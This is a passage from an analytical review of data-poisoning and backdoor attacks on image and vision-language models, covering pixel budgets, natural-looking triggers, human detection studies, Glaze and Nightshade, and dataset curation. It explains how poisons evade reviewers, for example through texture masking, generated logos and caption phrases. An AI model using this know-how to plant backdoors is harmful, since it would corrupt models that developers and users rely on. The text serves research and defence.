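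More poisons can also create a clue unrelated to the budget. *DPOison-VL* allows several poisoned examples to come from one photograph, each with its own perturbation. For the car task, 5% of the data is about 614 examples, but the attack had only 232 photographs to use. Each photograph it used must therefore have appeared at least 2.6 times on average, with slightly different noise. A reviewer who found two of these copies could compare them.

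Attacks are also weaker when the attacker doesn't know which encoder the victim uses. Qian made perturbations for one of three encoders and tested them on all three. Success averaged 81.2% on the encoder the attacker used and 68.8% on the other two. That drop of 12.4 points is a little more than half the drop from cutting the budget from 8 to 4 levels. All three encoders were trained to match pictures with text. The gap grew to about 30% with DINOv2, which was trained on pictures alone.

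The preference attack transferred less well. With perturbations made on Qwen3-VL-2B, it succeeded in 12.5% to 59% of cases on three other models, compared with at most 0.5% for unaltered pictures. Xu and colleagues also report a drop when they made poisons with a different model, though adding more poisons offset some of the drop for most tasks. An attacker could presumably also offset it with a larger budget, but none of these papers varies the budget and the encoder together, so the necessary increase is unknown.

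Processing the pictures before training weakens some poisons as well. Shadowcast still worked when training included random resizing and cropping, and it survived JPEG compression in three of four tasks. For DPOison-VL, cropping and resizing mostly raised the number of poisons needed, though the attack on faces still reached about 90% success when poisons made up 3% of the data. JPEG compression left the face attack strong, but it meant the traffic-light attack needed more poisons and kept the car attack weak even at the highest poison rates.

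A large perturbation budget doesn't guarantee that an attack will survive image processing. In experiments by Wang and colleagues on LLaVA-1.5, the arrangement of the perturbation again mattered more than its permitted size. VL-Trojan's success rate fell from 92% to 33% after random cropping and to 35% after JPEG compression, while MTAttack, whose triggers were designed to allow for such processing, stayed above 95%.

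Compression may nevertheless push attackers towards more visible perturbations. JPEG saves space mainly by discarding fine detail, so a perturbation that survives it has to work through coarser patterns, which people usually see more easily. None of the poisoning papers tests this by showing people both ordinary and compression-resistant poisons. Stronger cleaning methods may also push attackers towards more visible perturbations. When Qian used an image generator to add noise to each photograph and reconstruct it, attack success fell from 82% to 45%, but according to the paper, attacks with higher budgets could still get through.

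### Attacks with no budget at all

Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025) found in *VIP* that removing the budget meant to keep a perturbation hidden doesn't always make pictures look worse. Their attack protects privacy by altering a photograph so that a vision-language model overlooks a chosen object. It works on models that are already trained and poisons nothing, but it is a useful test of what a pixel limit does. They ran it on ImageNet photographs with two limits and with none, stopping once the model no longer reported the object.

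| Model | Budget | Object still detected | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP2-T5 | 20/255 | 30.8% | 0.938 | 0.039 |
| BLIP2-T5 | 51/255 | 12.2% | 0.804 | 0.175 |
| BLIP2-T5 | None | 6.1% | 0.893 | 0.097 |
| Instruct-BLIP | 20/255 | 39.6% | 0.937 | 0.039 |
| Instruct-BLIP | 51/255 | 7.9% | 0.638 | 0.387 |
| Instruct-BLIP | None | 10.5% | 0.864 | 0.127 |

Pictures made without a limit scored clearly better on both measures than those made with a limit of 51 levels, and on BLIP2-T5 the attack without a limit also hid more objects. The smaller limit of 20 levels gave the best scores, but the object remained detectable in about a third of the pictures. The result is therefore evidence against large budgets and doesn't show that attackers should generally work without a budget.

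Brachemi Meftah and colleagues attribute the result to texture. In their examples, the perturbation is easier to see in flat areas than in busy ones, which agrees with the experiments on masking. They suggest that each region in effect has its own budget. A single limit that allows changes of 50 levels but not 60 permits a change that people would notice in the sky, yet rules out one that they might miss in gravel. An attack that can't make a large change in the gravel may have to spread smaller ones into the sky.

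This explanation is plausible but incomplete. An attack without a limit could have produced any of the pictures made at 51 levels, so the difference lies in which solutions the search happened to find. The study doesn't report how much of the perturbation fell in textured areas under each limit, or which pictures people thought looked better. SSIM penalises noise on plain surfaces heavily, so it would give a picture a higher score if the perturbation stayed in textured areas, and here that score probably matches what people see.

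The scores also show that an attack's budget is a poor measure of how much the attack actually changes a picture. At 20/255, the VIP pictures scored better on SSIM and LPIPS than DPOison-VL's pictures did at 8/255. The comparison is rough because the two papers used different photographs and may have used different versions of LPIPS. But a limit of 20 levels is only a maximum, and an attack that stops early can stay far below it.

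### The convention of 8/255 and 16/255

None of the four newer attack papers that poison training data or an agent's memory justifies its budget by what people can see. Shadowcast and DPOison-VL use 8/255 throughout, and Visual Inception uses it by default. MTAttack's default is 24/255. A budget of 16/255 is the largest that Qian tests and the smallest that Wang and colleagues test, so the two papers differ on whether it counts as conspicuous or discreet.

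The practice probably came with projected gradient descent, the method all four papers use to search for perturbations. Wang and colleagues and *DPOison-VL* credit this method to earlier work on adversarial images. It needs a limit on the perturbation, and the L-infinity norm is a convenient way to set one. The original argument for that norm was the precision of image files, which gives no reason to choose 8 or 16. Later papers can adopt a limit already in use to make their results comparable. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues, for instance, took their limit of 51 levels from the "strong" setting of an earlier study. Comparability is a good reason to reuse a limit, but it isn't evidence about whether people can see the perturbations.

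In Qian's sweep, attack strength grows more slowly beyond 8/255, which is a different justification for that budget. This may hold only for one attack on one kind of system. MTAttack still gained about 4 points between 16 and 24 levels, so the slowdown may begin at a different budget for other attacks.

Poisoning experiments rarely test whether people notice the perturbations. Three of the four papers, Shadowcast, MTAttack and DPOison-VL, report no such test, and the fourth, Visual Inception, reports ratings without describing how it obtained them. Duan and colleagues and the study of invisible backdoors in generated training data both tested people, who mostly missed the alterations. Neither result can be applied to Shadowcast or DPOison-VL, because hit rates at 8/255 vary widely between experiments.

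To measure the trade-off properly, researchers would make one set of poisons at several budgets, say 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels. They would train a model on each version and show the same pictures, mixed with unaltered ones, to people who had not seen the originals. This would give the attack's success rate and the viewers' hit and false-alarm rates at each budget. Qian's table comes closest to this but lacks the unaltered pictures.

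## Poison images with visible changes that look ordinary

A dataset reviewer who has no originals to compare against will accept a visibly altered picture if it doesn't look wrong. A change is invisible if people cannot tell the altered picture from the original, and unsuspicious if someone who has never seen the original has no reason to doubt the altered picture. Gilmer and colleagues illustrate unsuspicious changes with disguises. A defender who has never seen the attacker's bare face cannot judge how much a disguise changes it, only whether the attacker seems to be wearing a mask.

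A visible change can still look ordinary, and a norm measures neither visibility nor suspiciousness. Suppose a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels shows a white fence against a dark hedge, with 14 pickets and so 28 vertical edges, where pixel values jump between 40 and 200. Shifting the whole picture sideways by one pixel changes 28 columns by 160 levels. The L-infinity norm of this change is 160, and its L2 norm is about 21,900, seven times the largest L2 norm possible within an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Someone who flips between the two versions will see the fence jump, but someone without the original has no reason to be suspicious, since the photographer could have stood a little to one side. By contrast, faint lettering across a plain sky can stay within the budget and still look suspicious.

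### Reflections

*Reflection Backdoor* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2020) introduced an early attack of this kind, called Refool. It overlays a faint, often blurred copy of another photograph on a training picture, as if the camera had been behind glass, and leaves the label correct. The overlay serves as a backdoor trigger, because a model trained on such pictures learns to associate reflections with one class and later puts other pictures with reflections into that class. In the paper's experiments, the attack worked on 75% to 92% of test pictures, with poisons making up at most 3.27% of the training data.

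They argue that the attack is stealthy because reflections are common in real photographs, and they support this with example pictures and similarity scores. They did not test the pictures on people. For German traffic signs, they report an average SSIM of 0.828, a PSNR of 25.0 dB and a mean squared error of 73. The last two figures don't agree, since the PSNR implies a root-mean-square change of about 14 levels and the squared error implies 8.6. Both are larger than a budget of 8/255 allows. None of these scores can establish whether a reflection looks natural, because they only measure how close the picture is to the original. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) points out that the reflections were made by image editing and that it is unclear whether the attack would work with real ones.

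### Slight warping and a test of five triggers

In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) warp the image very slightly, as if it were printed on unevenly stretched rubber. They argue that people are good at spotting things that don't belong in a picture but poor at noticing small changes of shape.

They tested this on people and included Refool and three older triggers in the comparison. For each trigger, they mixed 25 photographs of traffic signs with altered versions of the same 25. The researchers explained to forty people how the attack worked and what it looked like, then asked them to judge whether each of the 50 pictures was genuine. The paper reports the share of wrong answers, and the hit rates, false-alarm rates and d′ below are calculated from it.

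| Trigger | Altered pictures called altered | Genuine pictures called altered | Rough d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 91.3% | 6.1% | 2.9 |
| Second image blended over the whole picture | 98.6% | 10.1% | 3.5 |
| Faint stripes | 97.3% | 2.6% | 3.9 |
| Reflections (Refool) | 97.7% | 13.1% | 3.1 |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 61.4% | 17.4% | 1.2 |

Warping was much harder to spot than the other triggers, but people still called warped signs altered three and a half times as often as genuine ones. This result does not support the paper's description of the pictures as undetectable by humans. Nguyen and Tran note that people missed 38.6% of the warped signs, "not far away" from the 50% expected from random answers. That comparison ignores the false-alarm rate. People answering at random would have called genuine signs altered about as often as warped ones.

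The reflections did badly for a trigger meant to look natural, but the test was severe. Participants knew to look for reflections, and each set also contained the unaltered version of every altered sign. A reviewer with neither advantage might see the same reflection and think only that the photograph is poor. The test did not measure whether participants would have excluded the picture from a dataset.

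WaNet poisons training images by warping them and giving them false labels, so a label check would catch them. Nguyen and Tran assume that the attacker trains the model and delivers it finished, so no outside reviewer sees those images. The warping has to go unnoticed later, when someone gives the model a warped image.

### Everyday objects

An attacker can avoid editing pictures by putting a real object in front of the camera. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) used photographs of volunteers wearing sunglasses, a bandana, clip-on earrings, coloured stickers, white tape or temporary face tattoos, with each object serving as a trigger for face recognition. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* lists other physical triggers, including shop-bought T-shirts and traffic cones. The traffic-cone attack, however, poisoned the dataset with digitally altered pictures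 and used real cones only to set off the backdoor afterwards. When the poison images are photographs of a real object, they have no unaltered originals to compare them with, so there is no perturbation to measure.

Some of these objects look more ordinary than others. Few people would question a photograph of someone in sunglasses, but white tape on a cheek might prompt a second look. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024) uses seven triggers for faces, chosen partly by the question "Does the trigger look natural on human face?" That is the right question for a reviewer who judges single images, but using it to choose triggers doesn't measure how often reviewers object to them.

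An ordinary trigger could also lead the model's owner to discover the backdoor, because the more common the object, the more often someone will wear it by chance and set the backdoor off. The same researchers took 8,104 extra photographs showing ten objects to check for such accidental activations.

### Pictures remade by generative models

An attacker can use an image generator to add an object to a picture without photographing the object. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) used one in *Silent Branding Attack* to insert a brand's logo into existing pictures, for example as a print on a backpack. An image generator trained on these pictures starts adding the logo to its own images even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

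Their human test is closer to dataset review than any of the others. Participants imagined that they were preparing training data and saw 25 poison images and 25 originals, one at a time, each with its caption. They could accept a picture or reject it as manipulated, poor in quality, badly matched to its caption, offensive or unsuitable for another reason. The researchers told them that some of the pictures had been manipulated. Participants still rejected few of the poison images as manipulated, although all 25 contained the same logo. They easily caught logos that the researchers had pasted onto pictures at random. (The paper gives the exact rates only in a chart.) GPT-4o, which also judged the pictures one at a time, rejected slightly more of the poison images than people did, but it rejected the originals almost as often.

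The changes were sizeable. The average PSNR was 24.8 dB for one set of pictures and 21.2 dB for the other, which corresponds to root-mean-square changes of roughly 15 and 22 levels. Jang and colleagues favoured complex pictures and left out those where the logo repeatedly failed to blend in, so the result doesn't describe pictures in general, but an attacker can select pictures in the same way.

*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* studies attacks on datasets that developers enlarge with generated variants of their photographs. Nobody expects these variants to match their source, and the paper argues that the usual flaws of generated pictures make a trigger harder to identify. Participants who tried to pick out the poison image were wrong 80.2% of the time, compared with the 80% expected from guessing. If all 20 participants judged all 600 groups of pictures,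 they made 12,000 choices, and chance alone would rarely move the average by more than 0.7 points. The result would then be much stronger evidence than a small study's failure to find a difference.

In *CBV*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) explicitly aim to make poison images look natural. Their attack leads vision-language models to describe people as dogs when a trigger is present. With poisons making up 5% of the data, it succeeded 84% to 88% of the time on image captions. They argue that earlier poison images leave visible specks in the background even when a norm limits the change, so they let an image generator redraw only the most meaningful part of the picture, without a pixel limit. The PSNR was 23 to 24 dB and the average SSIM was only 0.71. They report SSIM "only as a reference metric" because they were not trying to stay close to the original.

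Guo and colleagues did not test the pictures on people. They rely on examples, which they call "nearly indistinguishable from clean ones", but that describes invisibility, not naturalness. Their comparison with earlier attacks may also be unfair. They set the "perturbation rate" of those attacks to 0.1. If this means a tenth of the full range, it allows changes of 25.5 levels, three times the budget in the original Shadowcast experiments, which should make the noise easier to see. Setting SSIM aside was reasonable, but without a human test the paper has no measure of naturalness to replace it.

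### One photograph with three different changes

Three altered versions of a photograph of a dog on a lawn, with a plain garage door behind it, can show how the kinds of change compare. In the first, noise randomly raises or lowers every value by 8 levels. The second adds a faint reflection of a room, with a root-mean-square change of 14 levels. The third adds a tennis ball 45 pixels wide on the grass, which changes the values it covers by a root-mean-square of 80 levels. The outcomes in the table are predictions from the experiments, not results for this picture.

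| | Fine noise | Faint reflection | Added ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm (224 × 224, colour) | 3,104 | about 5,400 | about 5,500 |
| PSNR | 30.1 dB | 25.2 dB | 25.1 dB |
| Side-by-side comparison | Some people notice, mostly on the door | Most people notice | Nearly everyone notices |
| Single-image judgement | Depends on zoom and on knowing what to look for | Passes if the photographer could have been indoors | Passes if the light, shadow and edges look right |
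| Label check ("dog") | Passes | Passes | Passes |

When viewers can compare the poisoned image with the original, the noise is the hardest of the three changes to notice and the ball is the easiest. The order may reverse for someone who sees only the poisoned image, because a ball near a dog needs no explanation, while the only obvious explanations for speckle on a smooth door are a poor camera or heavy compression. The reflection and the ball have almost the same L2 norm and PSNR, but the reflection is plausible only if there could have been a window between the camera and the dog.

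A more detailed caption could change the last row. For example, "A dog on an empty lawn" fits the other two versions but is false for the one with the ball.

### Whether norm budgets still matter

These attacks underlie an argument that norm budgets have nothing to do with stealth. A budget separates stealthy poison images from conspicuous ones only if reviewers accept the images within it and reject the rest. But people spotted over 80% of the bird photographs perturbed at 8/255 and flagged few of the pictures with blended logos, whose average change was about twice as large or more. Reviewers also can't calculate the norm without the original image, and there is no norm to calculate when the change is a real pair of sunglasses.

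A poison image can exceed any of the usual budgets and still look ordinary, so a defence tested only on perturbations of up to 8/255 may offer no protection against an added logo or reflection. A budget is still useful for fine noise, because lowering it makes the same kind of noise harder to see. It also matters more when people have the original images, since they will notice an added ball at once but may well miss noise of 1 or 2 levels.

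### How ordinary-looking changes give themselves away

People often notice changes that researchers designed to look natural. They recognised nearly all of Refool's reflections and most of WaNet's warped signs, and in the SCOOTER study they noticed all six natural-looking attacks. An attacker who gives up the limit on pixel changes still has to make a convincing picture, and a few good examples aren't enough to show that an attack does this.

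Repetition can also expose the poison images. A model learns a trigger from many examples, so a reviewer who compares pictures may notice an object that keeps appearing. If a quarter of a dataset contains the same logo, a random sample of 20 pictures has a 98% chance of including at least two with it. At 5% the chance is 26%, and at 1% it is only 2%. Jang and colleagues found that poisoning a quarter of one dataset put the logo into only 10.5% of the pictures that the trained model generated. When they also added a common phrase such as "4K, high quality" to the captions of the poison images, poisoning 5% put the logo into 45.5% of pictures generated with that phrase. The phrase lets an attacker use far fewer poison images, which makes the repetition harder to find.

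People can miss a repeated change even after seeing many examples of it. The participants in that study saw the same logo in 25 pictures in succession and still flagged few of them. GPT-4o also missed many when it judged the pictures singly, but it could pick out the repeated logo when the researchers gave it several pictures together. After finding the logo in one picture, it consistently found it in later ones. Jang and colleagues present these results as examples, not as a measured detection rate. Refool would be harder to catch this way because its reflections differ from picture to picture, though a reviewer might find it suspicious that a fifth of the pictures in one class seem to have been taken through glass. A repeated object is also weak evidence of poisoning by itself, since many clean photographs contain ordinary objects such as sunglasses.

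Whether a change looks ordinary also depends on the rest of the dataset. The warped signs that people caught most often included a circular sign that was not quite round and another with a slightly curved edge. Real signs can look like that, but Nguyen and Tran report that such signs were uncommon in the dataset they used. Jang and colleagues found that logos stood out in smooth scenes such as snowfields, and that any change to the lettering at the bottom of a tarot card revealed the manipulation.

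This may help explain why the human tests disagree. The altered pictures that people mostly missed came from collections of AI-generated pictures, drawn tarot cards, or photographs mixed with generated variants. People detected the reflections, the warped signs and the six SCOOTER attacks far more often, and these all started from ordinary photographs. Viewers may attribute an odd detail in a generated picture to the generator, but they can't explain the same detail in a photograph that way. No experiment has yet tested this by making the same kind of change to both kinds of picture.

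## Experience with Glaze and Nightshade

Glaze and Nightshade are free programs that artists use to add perturbations to their own work before putting it online. These artists care how the result looks, whereas in most of the experiments described above, nobody needed the altered pictures to look good. Researchers at the University of Chicago develop both programs. By 2025, users had downloaded them more than 8.8 million times in total, according to the project page of LightShed, a method for detecting and removing such perturbations.

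### What the programs do to a picture

Glaze is meant to hinder style mimicry, in which someone trains an existing image generator further on perhaps 20 pictures by one artist and uses it to make new pictures in that artist's style. The program picks a different style, such as Van Gogh's, and perturbs each artwork so that its features move towards those of the same scene in that style (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, *Glaze*, 2023). A person should still see the artist's own style, but a generator trained on the altered pictures learns a blend of the two styles and imitates the artist badly.

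Nightshade produces clean-label poisons for the large collections of captioned web pictures on which companies train image generators. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) perturb an accurately captioned photograph of a dog so that its features resemble those of a cat. A generator trained on enough such pictures draws cats when someone asks for a dog. Few are needed because even a common word like "dog" applies to only about 0.1% of the training pictures. In the paper's tests, the attack succeeded 70% to 80% of the time with 50 poison images and more than 84% of the time with 200. The researchers offer Nightshade as a deterrent to companies that ignore artists' requests to leave their work out of training data.

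Both programs limit the change with LPIPS instead of a pixel norm. The budget p was 0.05 in most of the Glaze experiments and 0.07 in the Nightshade experiments. While searching for a perturbation, the programs weigh progress towards the target features against a penalty:

penalty = α × max(LPIPS − p, 0)

The penalty is zero while the change stays within the budget, then grows in proportion to the excess at a rate set by the constant α. A picture can therefore exceed the budget if the extra change brings its features close enough to the target. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) point out that the limit is soft and that LPIPS does not cap the change to any single pixel.

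No formula converts an LPIPS budget into levels out of 255, but Hönig and colleagues offer a rough comparison. They ran Glaze at its strongest setting and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, at 8/255. Judging by eye, they found that the Glaze pictures looked no more perturbed than the others, but they did not test this with other viewers. LPIPS also does not reliably predict what people will notice in a particular picture, so Glaze's use of it does not establish that the changes are invisible.

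### What artists said they would accept

Shan and colleagues surveyed 1,156 artists for the Glaze paper, recruited through professional groups and social circles. Each artist saw three randomly chosen pairs of original and altered images and said whether they would post the altered version on their own website instead of the original. Artists also rated the protection by comparing four imitations with four of the imitated artist's real works.

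| LPIPS budget | Artists willing to post the altered picture | Protection rated successful |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no change) | – | 4.6% |
| 0.03 | 94.3% | – |
| 0.05 | over 92% | 93.3% |
| 0.1 | shown only in a chart | 95.9% |
| 0.2 | over 32.8% | 96.1% |

On these figures, a budget of 0.05 was an easy choice, because raising it to 0.2 added less than three points of protection and put off well over half of the artists.

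The willingness figures are weaker evidence about visibility than they seem. The paper's introduction reports that 92% of artists found the perturbations "small enough not to disrupt the value of their art". That figure comes from asking artists whether they would post the picture, and an artist can see a change and still post it. About a third of the artists accepted the changes at 0.2, which the paper calls clearly visible. Some of the 92% may likewise have noticed the change at 0.05 and decided it was worth it.

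The artists' comments support this reading. One wrote, "I am willing to sacrifice a bit image quality for protection." Another already posted only low- to medium-resolution pictures, so losing a little more quality mattered little. More than 80% of the artists said they had used watermarks or reduced resolution, which usually degrade a picture more than a faint perturbation does.

The sample probably also pushed willingness up. 97% of respondents expected AI imitation to reduce some artists' job security, so most had a strong reason to want Glaze to work. The pairs were chosen at random, so respondents were presumably judging someone else's pictures, and artists may be fussier about their own. The paper doesn't break the answers down by type of art. If the 8% who were unwilling at 0.05 had mostly seen flat cartoons, the average would hide a serious problem for cartoonists.

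In the Nightshade paper's user study, 185 participants judged whether pictures from poisoned generators matched the prompts. They did not judge the poison images themselves, so the study provides no equivalent figure. Shan and colleagues describe the poison images as "visually identical" to the originals and illustrate this with examples.

### Which pictures show the changes

The developers' page for Glaze says that a treated artwork appears unchanged to human eyes, but it lists as a limitation that changes are more visible on art with flat colours and smooth backgrounds. One photographer who tested Glaze found artefacts in empty areas even at the low setting, and Scientific American has reported that the changes are sometimes noticeable.

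The most likely cause is the picture itself, because flat areas have no texture to mask a perturbation. The LPIPS budget does not fully correct for this because LPIPS, like SSIM, averages over the whole picture and can hide a local fault. Suppose a blotchy patch of sky fills a tenth of a photograph and has a local distance of 0.4 from the original, while the rest is almost untouched. The average is about 0.04, within Glaze's budget of 0.05, although a viewer may see the blotches at once.

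The strength of the change separately affects how visible it is. An oil painting with heavy brushwork may hide a perturbation at the highest setting, even though the lowest setting would spoil a comic strip. Using both programs on one picture presumably makes the changes easier to see, since the second program adds its changes to those of the first.

Whether people notice the changes also depends on who is looking. Artists know the original in detail and can zoom in for as long as they like, so their complaints are good evidence of what people can see when comparing the two versions side by side, but weak evidence that a website visitor or dataset reviewer, who sees only the altered version, would suspect anything.

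User reports can identify the kinds of pictures and users for which the changes matter. A few clear examples are enough to show that Glaze can leave visible marks on a flat background, even if a survey finds that the changes are hard to see on average. User reports also cover real artworks, screens and settings that a laboratory study might not include.

But they can't show how often the changes are visible. The number of complaints depends on how many pictures artists process, what share of them look visibly altered, and what share of the disappointed artists write about it. For example, if artists process a million pictures and post 1,000 complaints, the share with visible faults could be 0.1% if every fault draws a complaint, or 10% if only one in a hundred does. People who see nothing rarely write. The download count doesn't help either, because one person may download several versions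 and treat hundreds of pictures, or never treat any.

The reports also lack a false-alarm rate. An artist who has just run a program that adds faint marks will look for them, and may blame the program for grain or compression artifacts that were already there. A study could measure how often this happens by giving some artists an untreated copy, without telling any of them which copy they had.

### Settings and new versions

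Artists can choose how strongly Glaze alters a picture. Version 1.1.1, which Hönig and colleagues tested most fully, offered three intensities (Default, Medium and High). The program does not give an LPIPS budget for each, and its developers keep the code closed to make attacks harder. An artist therefore can't tell which row of the survey table applies to a given setting, and the 92% figure for a budget of 0.05 may not hold for the High setting.

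Glaze 2.0 was meant to help with the most difficult pictures. According to release notes quoted by Hönig and colleagues, it improved protection especially for "smooth surface art", such as anime and cartoons. The developers write on their page that it also "made great strides" in making changes less visible in flat colours and smooth backgrounds.

Hönig and colleagues found the opposite for one artist. They ran both versions on the work of Stas Voloshin, who draws in a cartoon style, and report that version 2.0 left more visible perturbations across the whole picture. They used the highest setting and judged the results by eye. The developers could still be right about lower settings or other artists, but neither side reports a test on viewers. The finding is plausible because stronger perturbations are easier to see in smooth art.

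### Better looks or better protection

A lower setting makes an artist's picture look better but should protect it less. This trade-off hardly mattered in the original survey, since a budget of 0.05 seemed to give both a good-looking picture and over 92% protection, though later tests made choosing a setting much harder.

Hönig and colleagues trained image generators on 18 pictures by each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary. Workers on Mechanical Turk then compared two imitations, one from a generator trained on protected art and one from a generator trained on the unprotected originals, and chose which had higher quality and which better fitted the artist's style. They would choose the imitation from protected art half the time if the protection had no effect, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

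| How the imitator treated the Glaze-protected art | Chosen for quality | Chosen for style |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 22.2% | 30.8% |
| Noisy upscaling | 39.4% | 41.6% |
| Best of four removal methods for each picture | 56.6% | 51.2% |

Hönig and colleagues calculate that the original Glaze results imply a figure of at most 10%. They measured figures two to three times as high, even without trying to remove the perturbation. They attribute much of the difference to their training script, which they took from a public library and had not designed to defeat Glaze. Artists can't control which script an imitator will use.

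Noisy upscaling was the most effective single method. It adds random noise to a picture and then has an image model clean and enlarge it, which redraws the fine detail and removes much of the perturbation. The last row somewhat overstates the imitator's success because it compares the best of four attempts with a single attempt from unprotected art. But a real imitator can also try several methods and keep the best result.

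The raters were not professional artists, who might have been harder to satisfy. Most artists Hönig and colleagues approached did not want to take part in a study of the tools' weaknesses. The protection's effectiveness also varied between artists. For one contemporary artist, even after noisy upscaling, raters preferred the quality of the imitation from protected art only 12% of the time, though generators also imitated that artist poorly from unprotected art.

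Hönig and colleagues used the High setting throughout, so these results describe Glaze at its most visible. An artist who chose a lower setting to make the changes less noticeable probably had even less protection.

In a published reply, the Glaze developers confirmed that noisy upscaling had a significant impact on version 1 of Glaze and some impact on version 2.0. They objected that the method also destroys the original art, because the upscaling model replaces real pixels with guesses. The damage is greatest in faces, textured work and high-contrast work. The developers first tested their own implementation and later acknowledged that Hönig and colleagues' code gave better-looking results. They released version 2.1 with added resistance to the method.

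The reply also concedes that smooth, flat-coloured styles are the most vulnerable to removal, so the artists whose pictures show the perturbation most clearly tend to get the least lasting protection. Both problems arise because flat backgrounds lack the texture that hides a perturbation from people and makes it harder for a model to remove without damaging the art.

According to Hönig and colleagues, noisy upscaling removed even the conspicuous marks that version 2.0 left on Voloshin's pictures. Visitors to an artist's website would still see the marks, while an imitator who removed them would train on a cleaner version.

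The two groups disagree about whether artists should use such tools. Hönig and colleagues argue that the tools create a false sense of security, since an imitator can keep a picture until a better removal method appears and the artist can't withdraw it. The developers acknowledge on their page that Glaze is "not a permanent solution", but compare it to antivirus software and spam filters, which remain useful although attackers sometimes beat them. An imperfect tool may still stop a careless imitator, but the case for using one is much stronger for a painter whose textured work hides the changes than for a cartoonist who has to publish visibly damaged pictures.

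Imitators may be able to remove protective perturbations with general image-editing models. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) compares such models with INSIGHT, an earlier method for removing Mist's perturbations. INSIGHT treats a photograph of the protected picture as a record of what a person sees and adjusts the file to match it. This relies on the perturbation being mostly invisible. If people can see blotches on a flat background, the photograph is likely to show them too.

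### Detection by machine

Computers may easily detect perturbations that people overlook, though early tests suggested otherwise. In the Glaze paper, a detector for unusual images found fewer than 53% of the treated ones. In the Nightshade paper, a filter that checks whether an image matches its caption caught 47% of the poison images while wrongly flagging 10% of clean ones.

*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) learns from examples of the tools' perturbations to recognise, estimate and subtract them. Anyone can produce as many examples as needed by running the public programs on ordinary pictures. LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade images with no false alarms on clean ones, far better than any group of viewers did in the single-image experiments at 8/255.

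LightShed succeeds because the perturbations follow regular patterns. Martin, Chan and Ma (2025) examined these patterns in more detail in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*. They treated nine pictures with Glaze, Nightshade or both, and found that LightShed's internal features grouped the pictures mainly by content, with smaller differences between the tools. They call the perturbations imperceptible but did not test this, because they assumed that the tools had ensured it.

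Martin and colleagues also report that Glaze concentrates its changes around objects and edges, where masking should help hide them, while Nightshade spreads further into the background, but these results are hard to rely on. They made their maps by blackening one patch of the clean picture at a time and measuring the average difference from the protected picture. Blackening a patch with a value of 200 creates a difference of about 200 levels, far larger than a perturbation of perhaps 5, so the maps must mostly show where the picture is bright. They acknowledge a version of this problem for a smooth cube, where the three maps looked nearly identical.

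The frequency analysis also doesn't show whether the perturbations are coarse patterns, which people see easily on plain backgrounds, or fine detail. One analysis of the cube found that Glaze weakened the coarsest components, and another found that it strengthened them.

Martin and colleagues also report that LightShed detected 50% of Glaze perturbations, 93.8% of Nightshade perturbations and 100% when both tools had been used. These rates match 24, 45 and 48 out of the 48 synthetic test pictures for each type of noise. They can't be rates for the nine treated pictures, since no number out of nine gives 93.8%. The researchers made the synthetic pictures by laying perturbations over a clean picture through masks of different strengths, so the 50% figure doesn't mean that Glaze escapes detection half the time when artists use it normally.

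LightShed flagged 30.6% of the synthetic pictures with the faintest mask and 72.2% of those with medium-strength masks. A lower setting may therefore make a protected picture harder for a machine to detect, as well as better looking. But a fainter perturbation should also move the picture's features less, so an artist who avoids detection this way may have little protection left.

In the Nightshade paper, Shan and colleagues argue that detection would not defeat the tool's purpose, because a company that recognised the poison images would have to leave them out of its training data, which is what the artists want. This holds if the company can only detect the images, but with LightShed it could clean them and train on them anyway.

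## What reviewers of image datasets can inspect

LAION-5B, a public list of links to captioned pictures on the web, has about 5.85 billion entries. A person who looked at each picture for one second would need about 185 years without stopping, or almost 900 years working eight hours a day, 230 days a year. But one person could spend a minute on each of the 3,550 pictures in a Shadowcast training set with 50 poisons and finish within eight working days.

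Whether people can see a perturbation therefore matters most for small collections. People look at hardly any of the images in a web collection, so an attacker has little need to hide the change. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that poison images in such uncurated collections don't need to get past human annotators.

### What people check and what software checks

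In *FineVision*, Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025) combined more than 200 public datasets into one collection for training vision-language models. It has 17 million images and 24 million samples, most of which pair an image with questions and answers about it. For each source, a reviewer assessed the plan for converting the data, examined a trial run of the conversion script and then checked a random sample of the output. The reviewer looked at whether the script had used all the original annotations and whether the result was well formatted and varied. The paper's account of this workflow doesn't give the sizes of the random samples. If reviewers had read 100 samples from each of the final 185 subsets, they would have seen 0.08% of the collection.

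Software made the remaining checks, discarding files that would not open, and language models scored each of the 89 million question-and-answer turns from 1 to 5 for qualities such as relevance and how well the question fitted the picture. None of these steps looks for altered pixels. A clean-label poisoned image opens normally and its text matches what it shows, so it should pass them all. The scores were not used for strict filtering either, because models trained on the broader data did better.

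Other recent projects also rely mainly on software. *OmniMoE-VL* (2026) describes a search for exact and near-duplicate images that found test-set images in the training data under other entries or file paths. The search was meant to keep test questions out of training, not to detect tampering. *Evian* (2026) calls reliable curation of such data at scale an open problem and criticises the field's reliance on coarse filters.

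In some projects, models even write the captions. For *Apertus 1.5* (2026), an open model that takes text, pictures and sound, vision-language models replaced missing, repetitive or uninformative captions from some sources. This could accidentally make a few poisoned images harmless. If a perturbation gives a picture of a dog the features of a cat and also fools the captioning model, the new caption may say "cat", which matches those features. A person would then see a wrong caption on a picture that no longer does its intended harm. If the captioning model isn't fooled, it writes "dog" and the poison still works.

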